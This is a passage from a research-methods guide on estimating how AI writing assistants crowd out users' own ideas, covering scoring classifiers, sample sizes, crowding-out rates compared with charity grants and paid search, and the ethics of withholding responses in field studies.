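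In practice the gain may be smaller. Batistoni and colleagues used a version of this method, and in Sweden their best model improved precision as much as adding up to 15% more participants would have. An ordinary regression on four survey questions about vaccines came within 3 percentage points of that gain. In Ghana, where the survey had not asked about attitudes to vaccination, the models did not improve precision. Researchers should also keep the employees they use for the correction out of the model's training data, because a model trained on their answers will appear more accurate than it is.

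### When these methods are good enough

Recall is useful when it is too late for an experiment, for example because everyone in a company has already used the assistant. It can also suggest objections to study. Before relying on it for an estimate, the researcher should test the same questions in a randomized study of similar letters. Employees who saw the assistant's response guess what they would have written without it, and the researcher compares their guesses with what employees who didn't see it wrote. If 36% guess that they would have raised the objection and 35% of the other group raised it, the questions work well enough to estimate an average. Individual guesses may still be wrong, since employees who wrongly say they would have raised the objection can offset those who wrongly say they wouldn't have.

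A simulation should first have to predict what employees write when the assistant stays silent, and do so better than both the average answer and a regression on a few facts, such as whether someone has organised a rota. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) expresses a model's predictive value as an equivalent number of real observations. With data from a US household survey, that number ranged from about 20 for hourly wages to about 600 for home ownership. If simulating the letter is only as informative as observing 20 employees, it would be simpler to withhold the response from another 20.

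A simulation that passes this test may still get effects wrong. To estimate effects, it should also reproduce the results of randomized studies of several different responses more accurately than a forecast that no response has any effect. A single study may be too small to show whether it does. In the Swedish vaccination trial, predicting no effect for any treatment gave a typical error of 2.3 points, while the models trained on part of the trial had errors of 2.3 to 3.0 points.

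Until a simulation passes both tests, a designer can use it to decide which arguments to try first in a real experiment, where a bad prediction only wastes some effort. Researchers should repeat the tests when they change the model or the kind of response, because success with arguments about recruitment is only weak evidence that the simulation will work for other responses, for example summaries of the whole letter.

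## Scoring answers and choosing the sample size

The figures so far assume that a researcher can tell whether an employee raised staff cover. This takes judgment in real letters, because people rarely use those exact words, and some who do are making a different point.

| Sentence in a letter | Does it raise the objection? |
|---|---|
| "Nobody would be here to answer the phones on Fridays." | Yes |
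| "What if a client rings while we're all at the beach?" | Yes, in other words |
| "We could stagger our days off so that someone is always in." | Yes, by answering it |
| "Staff cover would get easier, because fewer of us would be off sick." | No, it takes the opposite stance |

The third kind of sentence is probably the most common, since an employee who wants a four-day week has little reason to state an objection without answering it. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026), a study of which arguments AI models raise on contested questions, uses three codes: a text can assert a point, mention it only to dismiss it, or not mention it. For preempted thoughts, the first two should both count, because an employee who rebuts the objection has thought of it.

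The scoring rule must also specify how broad the thought is. "Who'll sign for deliveries?" doesn't mention phones, but it expresses the same worry. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for inventions, which can work in the same way but differ in their details. A workable rule for the letter is to count any concern that work will go undone because people are away on the fifth day.

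### Coders, readers, classifiers and embeddings

Human coders can apply such a rule to all four sentences, but they don't always agree. For *GoodPoint* (2026), three experienced researchers judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. Their agreement was about 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's two coders, who checked texts for points on a fixed list, reached 0.85 on a similar scale. The materials differed, but deciding whether a letter raises staff cover is presumably easier than deciding whether two letters express the same thoughts. Coders also need examples of near misses. One example in the instructions in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) is "fresh food is often more expensive", which is related to the claim that fruit improves health but doesn't express the same idea.

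A panel of blinded readers can show what an employer would take from the letter. But readers may miss an objection that the writer only hints at, and they may credit a fluent writer with more thought than a clumsy one. Hiding which letters involved AI doesn't prevent this, because the polish is still visible. The panel used by Röttger and colleagues rated AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer than the same writers' own paragraphs.

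A language model can apply the coders' rule to thousands of letters. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's check, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with each of the two coders (0.90 and 0.89) slightly more than the coders agreed with each other. But all the texts in that check were AI-written, and employees' drafts will be messier. A model may also overlook the staggered days off unless it is told that an answer to the objection counts.

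The cheapest method uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The researcher measures how close a sentence is to "Nobody will be here to answer the phones" and counts it if the similarity passes a threshold. Sentences that share wording tend to score higher. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed filter meant to detect when rewriting had changed an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96 out of 1. For the letter, "Staff cover would get easier" might therefore score higher than the sentence about the beach, although only the beach sentence raises the objection. Frias's test sets were small, and the best embedding models did much better than the one in the filter. Still, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional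 Lens* (2026), embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgments of whether two texts meant the same.

Embeddings are more useful for narrowing down what a person or language model has to read. *GoodPoint* used them to discard pairs of comments that were unlikely to match, then had a language model judge the rest. The researcher should still read some of the discarded text, because it may mention the beach.

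### Equal scoring errors

Suppose a classifier detects 85% of the letters that raise staff cover and correctly scores 90% of those that don't. The true rates are 35% without the response and 20% with it, as before. The classifier reports:

without the response: 0.85 × 35% + 0.10 × 65% = 36.25%

with the response: 0.85 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 25%

Both rates are too high because false alarms outnumber missed objections, yet the 15-point difference has shrunk to 11.25 points. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give the general rule:

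measured difference = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

Here the multiplier is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. The rule describes the average over many studies. In a single small study, the measured effect can also be too large, as *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these errors. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), most combinations of model and prompt were about 85% accurate at judging whether online replies were rational, but they gave very different estimates of how many replies were rational. Two equally accurate classifiers may make different mistakes, with one mostly missing objections and the other mostly flagging objections that aren't there.

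### Errors that differ between groups

A classifier that is more accurate on AI-polished text than on unaided text can create a false effect, whereas shrinkage only makes a real one harder to find. Suppose employees who see the argument about recruitment accept some of the assistant's sentences, so their letters are more polished. The classifier detects 95% of the objections in these letters and 70% in the others, and its false-alarm rate is 10% in both groups.

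| | Response withheld | Response shown | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates if the response changes nothing | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| What the classifier reports | 31% | 39.75% | +8.75 points |
| True rates if the response preempts the objection | 35% | 20% | −15 points |
| What the classifier reports | 31% | 27% | −4 points |

In the first case, the assistant appears to help people think of objections when it actually has no effect. In the second, the estimate misses most of the harm. Recruiting more employees would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

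Some evidence suggests that models do respond to polish. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) had two models grade short essays and informal versions of the same essays. Though told to ignore style, the models took off an average of 1.9 and 1.2 points out of 10 for informality. The study was small, used models that are now old, and concerned grades, which leave more room for taste than a yes-or-no question about staff cover. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) is closer to the problem here. It found that after a language model had rewritten people's texts, classifiers more often labelled the writers as Democrats, even when they were Republicans.

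Researchers can check the classifier by having people code a random sample of letters from every condition and comparing their codes with the classifier's. Testing it only on other texts is not enough, because it may make different errors on them. For example, Su and colleagues used a classifier to detect arguments in drafts about the four-day week. It scored well on 30 essays from an outside collection, but that doesn't show whether it worked equally well in each of their groups.

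The researcher can also use the hand-coded letters to correct the estimate, by the same method as for simulated answers, but has to correct each group separately. In the second case in the table, the classifier's rate is 4 points too low for one group and 7 points too high for the other, which averages to 1.5 points too high when the hand-coded letters are pooled. Subtracting 1.5 from both rates gives 29.5% and 25.5%, which leaves the effect at −4 points. Separate corrections give 31 + 4 = 35% and 27 − 7 = 20%, which recovers the true effect of −15 points. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) proves that hand-coding more letters doesn't reduce the bias of a pooled correction.

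Another remedy is to measure the classifier's error rates once and divide the effect by the multiplier, as in 11.25 / 0.75 = 15. This works if the error rates are the same in both groups. Yeste and Rosso tried corrections based on this assumption when comparing the values expressed in party manifestos and news articles. The classifier's errors differed between the two, and the corrections inflated the differences in values by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9.

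Separate corrections need a lot of hand-coding. With 100 hand-coded letters from each group, the corrected effect in the example would have a margin of error of about 10 points, even if the classifier had scored thousands more. The margin would be about 12 points using only the hand-coded letters. Coding every letter by hand is therefore simpler for a study of a few hundred letters. At two minutes each, a coder can finish 270 letters in nine hours.

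### How many employees to recruit

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. With two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the rates without and with the response. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With perfect scoring, the study needs:

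7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.16) / 0.15² = about 135 people per group

With the classifier that detects 85% of objections and correctly scores 90% of absences, the measured rates are 36.25% and 25%, so it needs:

7.85 × (0.2311 + 0.1875) / 0.1125² = about 260 people per group

Imperfect scoring has almost doubled the number of people the study needs. If the effect has been overestimated, the study must be larger still. For example, detecting a drop from 35% to 27.5%, half of what was expected, takes about 600 people per group even with perfect scoring.

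### Many letters from one person

A researcher who needs 270 letters might ask 27 employees to write ten each, about different proposals that all raise the question of staff cover. But someone who has organised a rota will probably mention cover in most of their letters, so the tenth letter adds little to the first nine. If the researcher randomizes by person, the number of letters has to increase by this factor, known as the design effect:

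design effect = 1 + (letters per person − 1) × correlation between one person's letters

With ten letters each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 270 letters give about as much information as 73 letters from different people, so the study needs about 1,000 letters from 100 employees. An analyst who treats the 270 letters as independent will report a margin of error about half what it should be.

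Randomizing moments changes this calculation because each person contributes to both conditions. The employee who has organised a rota raises staff cover more often whether or not the response appears, so this habit no longer creates a difference between the conditions. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) derives a sample size formula for trials of this kind with yes-or-no outcomes. Its example is a trial of Drink Less, an app that helps people drink less alcohol. Every evening for 30 days, the trial randomly assigned each of 349 people to receive no notification, a standard message or a new one, and recorded whether they opened the app within the hour.

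People opened the app on 3.6% of evenings without a notification. The standard message made this 3.62 times as likely, and the new messages made it 3.27 times as likely. Lin and Qian calculate that a trial would need 1,197 people to detect the difference between the two kinds of message with 80% power. The simpler formula above gives about 1,190 if every evening is treated as independent, so in this design repeated evenings from one person provide almost as much information as evenings from different people. Lin and Qian's formula assumes that outcomes on different evenings are unrelated. In their simulations, trials sized with it still had enough power when outcomes were related, provided that the average rate assumed in planning was right.

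More moments per person can't fully replace more people, though. If the response preempts some employees and prompts others, a study of 27 employees may include too many of one kind, however often each of them pauses.

Outcomes are also rarer at single moments than over whole letters. An employee may pause ten times in a letter but raise staff cover only once. Suppose the rates per pause are a tenth of the earlier ones, 3.5% without the response and 2% with it. The study then needs about 1,860 pauses in each condition, or 372 employees in total with ten eligible pauses each, compared with 270 employees when each writes one letter and the outcome is the whole letter. If many pauses are ineligible, the study needs more than 372 employees.

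False alarms distort the measured rates far more when the outcome is rare. With the classifier that has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the measured rates per pause would be about 12.6% and 11.5%, most of the flagged pauses would be false alarms, and the study would need about 13,000 pauses in each condition. Coders should therefore check every pause the classifier flags and a random sample of the rest.

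Lin and Qian advise planners who are unsure of the effect, the usual rate or the share of eligible moments to use the low end of the plausible range for each.

### Employees who leave

Some employees will close the document if the assistant doesn't respond. Suppose each group has 200 employees. With the response, all 200 finish and 40 bring up staff cover. Without the response, 20 close the document before finishing, and 70 of the remaining 180 bring up staff cover.

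Comparing only the finished letters gives 20% against 38.9%, an effect of −18.9 points. The researcher should also report a range, as with employees who give up during a delay. The effect is −15 points if none of those who left would have raised the objection (70/200 = 35%) and −25 points if all of them would have (90/200 = 45%). Recruiting replacements for those who leave restores the size of the group but doesn't narrow the range.

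Saving drafts automatically lets the researcher define the outcome as whether the employee raised staff cover in the document within 20 minutes, counting anyone who leaves without doing so as a no. This changes the estimand, since some of those who leave will finish the letter at home or with another chatbot. To study the letter the employer receives, the researcher has to follow up with those who left.

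### Fixing the rule in advance

A researcher who tries several scoring rules after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the answer they want. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. By choosing among these models and a few versions of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of the effect for 68.3% of those with one.

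Honest researchers also often reached wrong conclusions, for about 31% of hypotheses even with the best models in the study. Missed effects were more common than false positives. Newer models should make fewer errors, but a researcher still has to choose one, and that choice can affect the result.

The researcher should develop the scoring rule on pilot letters and register it before scoring the real ones. The registered plan should define an objection and state the time window, the exact model and prompt, and how to treat rebuttals, disagreements between coders, and employees who leave. Mozer warns that providers often update models without notice, so the researcher should score all the letters with the same version. If the rule turns out to be bad, the researcher can also report a better one, labelled as added afterwards.

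### No effect, or too little data

Suppose a study has 40 employees in each group, and 14 raise staff cover in the group without the response, compared with 12 in the group with it. That drop of 5 percentage points is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the assistant makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 25 points to a rise of about 15, so the data fit both a large loss and a sizeable gain. A study this small would miss a true 15-point drop about two times in three. When it did find a significant drop, the estimate would usually be at least 19 points, which overstates the true effect.

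The Drink Less trial found no significant difference between the standard and new messages in getting people to open the app, but the interval ran from the standard message being 3% less effective to 27% more effective. The trial therefore can't show that the messages work equally well.

To support a claim of no important effect, the researcher first chooses the largest effect that would be too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the true rate is 35% in both groups, this takes about 1,560 people per group for 80% power, more than ten times as many as detecting a 15-point drop.

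Poor scoring makes a false claim of equivalence more likely. If the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by only 20 points, a true drop of 15 points appears as a drop of 3, and a large study could wrongly conclude that the effect is under 5 points. Hand-coding letters from both groups would reveal the problem.

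## Estimating how much of the user's thinking was crowded out

A letter about a four-day week contains many ideas besides staff cover, and an assistant that offers five arguments may displace several of them. The crowding-out rate is the number of ideas that users lose for each idea the assistant supplies. Economists have long estimated the same kind of rate for charities, measuring how much private giving a charity loses for each dollar it receives from the government.

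### Government grants and private gifts

Suppose donors care only about how much a charity has to spend, not about who provides the money. If the government taxes them to give the charity $1,000, they will give $1,000 less, and the crowding-out rate will be 1. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) explains that this prediction can fail when donors have other motives, such as the "warm glow" of giving. The rate is also hard to estimate. A natural disaster, for example, makes both donors and governments give more, so an analyst who compared years with large and small grants might conclude that grants attract donations even if they don't.

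Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied tax returns from 8,062 American charities. An ordinary regression suggested that grants attracted donations. They then used only the changes in grants that accompanied changes in the seniority of a state's members of Congress. Seniority can affect how much federal money reaches a state's charities, but presumably doesn't directly affect how generous its residents are. By this estimate, each $1,000 of grants lowered private giving by $727.

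The obvious explanation is that donors heard about the grant and felt less need to give. But the charities had also changed their behaviour. For each $1,000 they received, they spent $137 less on fundraising. Each of those dollars would have brought in between $5.60 and $5.70, so they lost $772 by asking less. The direct effect on donors is what remains:

direct effect = total effect − effect of reduced fundraising = −727 − (−772) = +$45

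If the charities had kept asking, donors would have given slightly more than before. The government could therefore prevent the loss by requiring charities that accept grants to keep up their fundraising. That rule would do little if donors were cutting back on their own. A rate of 0.73 is compatible with either explanation.

The estimate also depends on which charities the analysis includes. The study's working paper, Andreoni and Payne (2010), reports rates from 0.55 to 0.77 when it leaves out one type of charity at a time, and 1.26 when it adds environmental charities. Later work by Andreoni and others found a rate close to 1 in Canada, while lottery grants in Britain seemed to attract other income, especially to small charities. If the rate varies this much for something as uniform as money, a rate measured with one assistant and one kind of letter probably won't apply to other assistants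 or other kinds of writing.

### Paid and unpaid clicks at eBay

Search advertising is a closer parallel to an assistant that responds before the user has finished thinking. Someone who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine probably wants to visit eBay, and the results page shows a paid link to eBay above an unpaid one. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes what happened when eBay stopped paying for these links on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine in March 2012.

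After eBay stopped advertising on Microsoft's search engine, clicks from there to eBay fell by 5.6%, but most of that drop was seasonal. Compared with Google, where the advertisements continued, the loss was about 0.5% of all clicks, or 1.5% of the paid ones. So for every 100 paid clicks that eBay gave up, it gained about 98 or 99 unpaid ones, which is a crowding-out rate of about 0.98. Given sampling error, the rate could be between roughly 0.9 and 1.1.

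eBay also stopped advertising on other searches, such as "used gibson les paul", for 60 days in about 30% of the United States. These advertisements had raised sales by only 0.66%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average concealed a difference between customers. New customers, and people who had bought only one or two things in the previous year, bought more when they could see the advertisements. Frequent customers did not, yet they accounted for most of the cost. An assistant's average rate could similarly combine beginners who lose almost nothing with experienced writers who lose a lot.

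### The rate for an assistant

To estimate the rate for the letter, a researcher randomly gives some employees the assistant for the whole session and withholds it from the rest, then counts the distinct ideas in each letter.

crowding-out rate = (own ideas without the assistant − own ideas with it) / ideas the assistant supplied

An idea an employee writes is their own unless the assistant showed it first. The assistant supplies any idea it shows before the employee writes it. Suppose that employees without the assistant have 6 ideas on average, while those with it have 3.5 of their own and are supplied with 5. The crowding-out rate is (6 − 3.5) / 5 = 0.5, so employees have on average half an idea fewer of their own for each idea the assistant supplies.

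An employee who uses all five suggestions still ends up with 8.5 ideas instead of 6. At a rate of 1, each suggestion used would replace one of the employee's own ideas, and above 1 the letter would contain fewer ideas than the employee would have had alone. A negative rate means crowding in, where the assistant helps people come up with more ideas of their own.

If the number of ideas per letter has a standard deviation of 2.5 and coders match ideas accurately, a study with 200 employees in each group would estimate the rate of 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.1.

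As with the charities, the rate doesn't show how the loss came about. The suggestions may drive out particular thoughts, or employees may stop looking for ideas sooner. Suppose the five suggestions lead an employee to stop thinking 4 minutes earlier, and each of those minutes would have produced half an idea. Stopping early then explains 4 × 0.5 = 2 of the 2.5 lost ideas, and the other 0.5 is a direct effect of the suggestions. A designer could recover most of the loss by encouraging employees to keep going for another 4 minutes. If employees thought for as long as before but the suggestions steered them away from their own ideas, the designer would have to change the suggestions.

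The effect of an extra minute of writing is hard to estimate. Comparing quick writers with slow ones won't work, because people with more to say take longer. Andreoni and Payne had the same problem when estimating the effect of fundraising. They used changes in charities' debts and in what charities paid for their premises, assuming that these affect how hard a charity asks for money but that donors don't notice them. A researcher studying letters doesn't need that assumption, because the software can assign minimum writing times at random.

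### Ideas the assistant voiced and ideas nobody voiced

When a paid click replaces an unpaid one, the shopper still arrives at eBay. Similarly, some lost ideas still come up, as when the employee would have thought of recruitment but the assistant mentioned it first, while others never come up. The table separates the two kinds for an assistant that gives every employee the same five arguments. The figures are invented, except in the staff cover row, which repeats the earlier example for whole sessions.

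| Idea | Supplied by the assistant | Own idea, per 100 employees without the assistant | Own idea, per 100 employees with it | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much output in four days | Yes | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Better-rested staff | Yes | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Easier recruitment | Yes | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Fewer sick days | Yes | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Lower energy bills | Yes | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| More time with family | No | 80 | 60 | 20 |
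| Less commuting | No | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| A trial period | No | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Staff cover | No | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Colleagues who work part-time | No | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| What competitors do | No | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The first five rows add up to 150 lost ideas per 100 employees, or 1.5 per employee. The assistant voiced all of these, so the employee could still put them in the letter. The other six rows add up to 100 lost ideas, or 1.0 per employee, which nobody voiced. The two groups add up to the 2.5 lost ideas per employee.

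The second kind matters more because nothing takes the place of the missing idea. An employee who would have thought of recruitment can still read about it on the screen and decide whether to use it, but one who would have thought of staff cover may never consider it, and the employer then gets a letter without it. The loss also adds up across a company, because everyone sees the same five arguments while the other six ideas become rarer, falling from 3.1 per employee to 2.1. Improving the wording of the five arguments wouldn't fix this, and might make it worse if employees found the page more convincing and stopped looking for their own ideas sooner.

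The split is possible because the group without the assistant shows how often each idea comes up unaided. Like any randomized comparison, it works only for groups. The figures imply that the assistant kept about 35 of every 100 employees from thinking of recruitment on their own, but they can't be used to identify those employees.

Each entry in the last column is also a net loss, because employees whom the assistant prompted offset some of those it preempted. Applying the earlier limits on the share of preempted users to each row separately gives a range of 2.5 to 4.7 lost ideas per employee, and 1.0 to about 2.5 for the ideas that nobody voiced. The crowding-out rate of 0.5 is based on the lowest figure.

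Most real assistants adapt their suggestions to the draft, which complicates the split. If the assistant tends to suggest recruitment to people who are already writing about hiring, those people would have raised it more often than the 60% in the table even without the suggestion. One solution is to have the assistant draw its five suggestions at random from a longer list. For each idea, some employees will then have seen it and others will have seen different suggestions.

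### When users ignore the help

Not everyone reads what an assistant offers. Suppose that 80% of employees read all five suggestions, while the other 20% close them unread and write exactly as they would have alone. The average employee with the assistant then reads 0.8 × 5 = 4 ideas and loses 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. Dividing the 2 lost ideas by the 4 read gives 0.5, the same rate as when everybody reads the suggestions. Dividing by the 5 shown gives 0.4, which understates the effect on people who read them.

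Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. An instrument changes how much help people get and affects the outcome only through that help. For the charities, the instrument was seniority in Congress, and for the letter it is the random draw that decides who has the assistant.

rate = (own ideas without the assistant − own ideas with it) / (ideas read with the assistant − ideas read without it)

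The last term is zero unless employees in the other group get ideas from somewhere else, such as another chatbot.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the assistant affects people only through the ideas they read. Employees who close the suggestions still have to stop to do so, and some may spend time waiting for a better one. If each of them loses one idea as a result, the group loses an average of 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 ideas per person, and the ratio rises to 0.55 even though reading a suggestion does no more harm than before.

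Giving someone the assistant must also not lead them to read fewer ideas than they would without it. This could happen if an employee gives up a more talkative chatbot to use the one their employer provides. Employees also should not pass suggestions to colleagues who are supposed to be writing alone.

The software has to record who reads the suggestions, which is harder than recording what it displays. If the true share is 60% rather than 80%, employees read 3 ideas instead of 4, and the rate is 2/3 = 0.67. Making employees click to open each suggestion would give a better count, but it would also slightly change the assistant being measured.

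When few people read the suggestions, the estimate is very imprecise. With 200 employees in each group and only 10% reading, the margin of error grows from 0.1 to about 1, so an estimated rate of 0.5 would be consistent with both no crowding out and complete crowding out. Andreoni and Payne had a milder version of this problem. Their F-statistic for the link between seniority and grants was 7, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10, although their estimates passed other tests for weak instruments and were similar under three methods.

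Even a precise ratio describes only the people who read the suggestions because they had the assistant. It also averages over all five suggested ideas. The first might crowd out most of the lost ideas and the fifth almost none, so a designer can't infer from a rate of 0.5 that cutting the suggestions from five to four would preserve half an idea of the user's own.

Comparing employees who chose to read the suggestions with those who did not can be misleading, because the choice depends on how many ideas people already have. Here are two ways of dividing up the same 6 unaided ideas. In both, a reader comes up with 2.5 fewer ideas after reading five suggestions.

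| | Readers (80%), alone | Readers, with the assistant | Non-readers (20%) | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People short of ideas read more | 5.5 | 3 | 8 | (8 − 3) / 5 = 1 |
| Enthusiastic people read more | 6.5 | 4 | 4 | (4 − 4) / 5 = 0 |

The true rate is 0.5, but the first comparison gives 1 and the second gives 0. The randomized comparison gives 0.5 in both cases, because the whole group with the assistant averages 4 ideas of its own and the whole group without it averages 6.

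Blake and colleagues show how large such errors can be. They estimated the return on eBay's advertising at more than 4,100% from the ordinary relationship between spending and sales, and at about 1,400% after controlling for place and time. When they used the experiment's switching of advertisements on and off as the instrument, the estimate was −63%, a loss. People who already mean to buy something search for it and click on the advertisement, so spending and sales rise together even if the advertisement changes nobody's mind.

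### Advice that replaces correct answers and "I don't know"

No published study seems to have calculated this rate for letters, but one experiment on AI advice reports all the numbers needed for the ratio. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five studies about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model that the researchers chose because it got almost all of these questions wrong.

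In the first study, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The third study also scored whether answers were correct. For participants who earned nothing extra for accuracy, the results per 100 questions were:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17 | 1 |
| Correct | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong | 55 | 89 |

People with access to the AI gave 34 more wrong answers. The fall in "I don't know" answers can explain at most 16 of these, and the other 18 match the fall in correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the advice must have displaced some answers that people knew or could have reached. Participants were also more confident with the AI, at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 without it.

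On average, these participants asked for advice on 5.44 of the 6 questions and lost 0.18 × 6 = 1.08 correct answers, or about 0.2 (1.08 / 5.44) for each piece of advice. In the final study, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, as it does with an assistant that speaks unasked. The share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%, which is again a loss of 0.2 correct answers for each piece of advice. Among participants who gained or lost 10 cents per answer, the share fell only from 27% to 14%, so the number of correct answers that advice displaces depends partly on how much people care about being right.

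To answer these questions, people had to remember facts rather than think of arguments, and an assistant that is usually right might have a different effect. The wrong advice did make copied answers easier to identify, though. If the AI had been right, nobody could have told whether a participant had remembered a correct answer or copied it, and scores would have risen while people's own answers disappeared.

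### Teaching assistants who gave more feedback

An assistant can also lead people to contribute more. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a university machine learning course, where 11 teaching assistants graded homework and could add written comments. After they graded each answer, the software randomly either showed them an AI-written draft comment or showed none. Across 2,828 answers, the teaching assistants commented on 32.5% of those with a draft and 21.7% of those without one.

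Whether this is crowding in depends on which comments count as the teaching assistants' own. When they had a draft, they reported using it, with or without changes, in 54% of their comments. They therefore wrote comments without the draft's help on about 15% of answers, down from 21.7% when they had no draft. If only these comments count, each draft crowded out 0.07 comments on average. If every comment counts, the rate is −0.11, because 100 drafts led to about 11 extra comments.

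The interviews support something between the two. Teaching assistants said the drafts helped them put into words what they already wanted to tell the student. In those cases the draft supplied only the wording, so counting the comment as lost would be a mistake. The drafts also alerted them to errors they had missed. For 3.9% of the answers with a draft, they said they would have given a lower grade after reading it, so the draft had prompted a new thought.

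Charities put less effort into fundraising once they had grants, but teaching assistants spent about 11 seconds longer per answer on the feedback step when they had a draft. Timing may be one reason. The teaching assistants had already read and graded the answer, so they had done most of their thinking before the draft arrived, whereas a suggestion in the middle of a letter arrives while the writer is still thinking.

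The software's message that a draft was available may have caused some of the increase by reminding people to comment. The increase could also be understated, because several teaching assistants saved drafts they liked and reused them for other students, possibly including students whose answers came without a draft. If so, the 21.7% is too high as a measure of unaided comments, the true increase in feedback is larger than 11 points, and the true loss of unaided comments is smaller than 7 points.

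### Counting who spoke first

The Interpretive Override Score takes much less work to measure and needs no comparison group. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (Kim, 2026) describes it as the share of turns in a conversation in which a system interprets the user's emotion before the user does. If someone describes a bad day and the chatbot replies that they must feel lonely, that turn counts towards the score. In a simulation, telling users about the interpretations and letting them opt out reduced the score from 32.4% to 14.1%. Kim had planned a study with 48 people but not yet run it, so there is no evidence of how the score works with real users.

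A version for the letter would measure the share of ideas that the assistant voiced first, which in the example is 5 out of 8.5, or 59%. But this share doesn't measure what employees would have thought alone. If unaided employees have 6 ideas, the crowding-out rate is 0.5, and if they have only 3.5, the rate is 0. The letters and logs from employees with the assistant could be identical in both cases. The share can still show a designer how often the assistant voices an idea first, and unlike the crowding-out rate, it can be calculated for a single user.

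It also misses losses that occur after the user has spoken. Kim discusses a study of companion chatbots in which 36.3% of the chatbots' messages returned the user's words in a more polished form. Because the user speaks first, these exchanges don't raise the score, but the polished version may stop the user from looking for a better description. Kim concedes, "We do not yet measure what was preempted."

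Kim also cites psychological research suggesting that searching for a word for an emotion helps people to manage it, whichever word they find. If searching for an argument has a similar value, the employee lost something when the assistant voiced the 1.5 ideas, because the employee didn't have to look for them. Counting the ideas in letters can't detect that loss. A researcher could look for it by asking employees to defend the proposal in a meeting a week later, without the assistant, and comparing how well they handle the first question about the phones.

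## The ethics of withholding, delaying and recording

The best evidence of how assistants affect everyday thinking comes from people doing ordinary work, such as an employee writing a letter. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory study, these people do not expect researchers to interfere. Withholding a response may deprive them of help, delaying it may mislead them about why they are waiting, and recording their drafts may expose things they had decided not to say.

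### When withholding a response could do harm

Little is at stake in the letter about the four-day week. An employee who doesn't see the argument about recruitment may send a slightly weaker letter, or a better one if they write about staff cover instead. Nobody knows before the study which will happen, so the researcher isn't knowingly giving anyone the worse option.

Some people who write to a general-purpose assistant have chest pain, are thinking of suicide, or want to know whether an email asking for their password is genuine. A fast, correct response matters in these cases, and curiosity about what the user would have thought without the assistant can't justify withholding that response.

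Even an accurate filter will miss some emergencies. Suppose a study covers a million moments, 1,000 of them emergencies, and the filter catches 99% of these. Ten emergencies remain, and if the software withholds 40% of responses, about four people in an emergency get no answer. It is safer to specify what the study includes, such as letters and proposals in a word processor, than to include everything and try to filter out the dangerous parts. The filter is still necessary, because an employee may write a letter about an illness or harassment.

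The assistant generates its response before the random draw, so the filter can check both the draft and the response. If the response warns that the letter gives up a contractual right, the software should always show it. This check has to come before the draw so that it applies to both groups, and the results then don't cover cases with such a warning. Employees should also have a button that shows the response immediately. The analyst should keep those who press it in their original group, because they are probably the ones who were stuck.

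Limiting how many responses are withheld from each user prevents anyone from losing most of the help by chance, but it works badly when the software withholds responses often. With a limit of three withheld responses per letter, ten eligible pauses and a 40% chance of withholding, 83% of employees would reach the limit. The assistant would then have to respond at all their remaining pauses, so those pauses would drop out of the study. With a 10% chance, only 7% of employees would reach the limit. The study would need about three times as many pauses for the same precision, which seems reasonable when the help matters.

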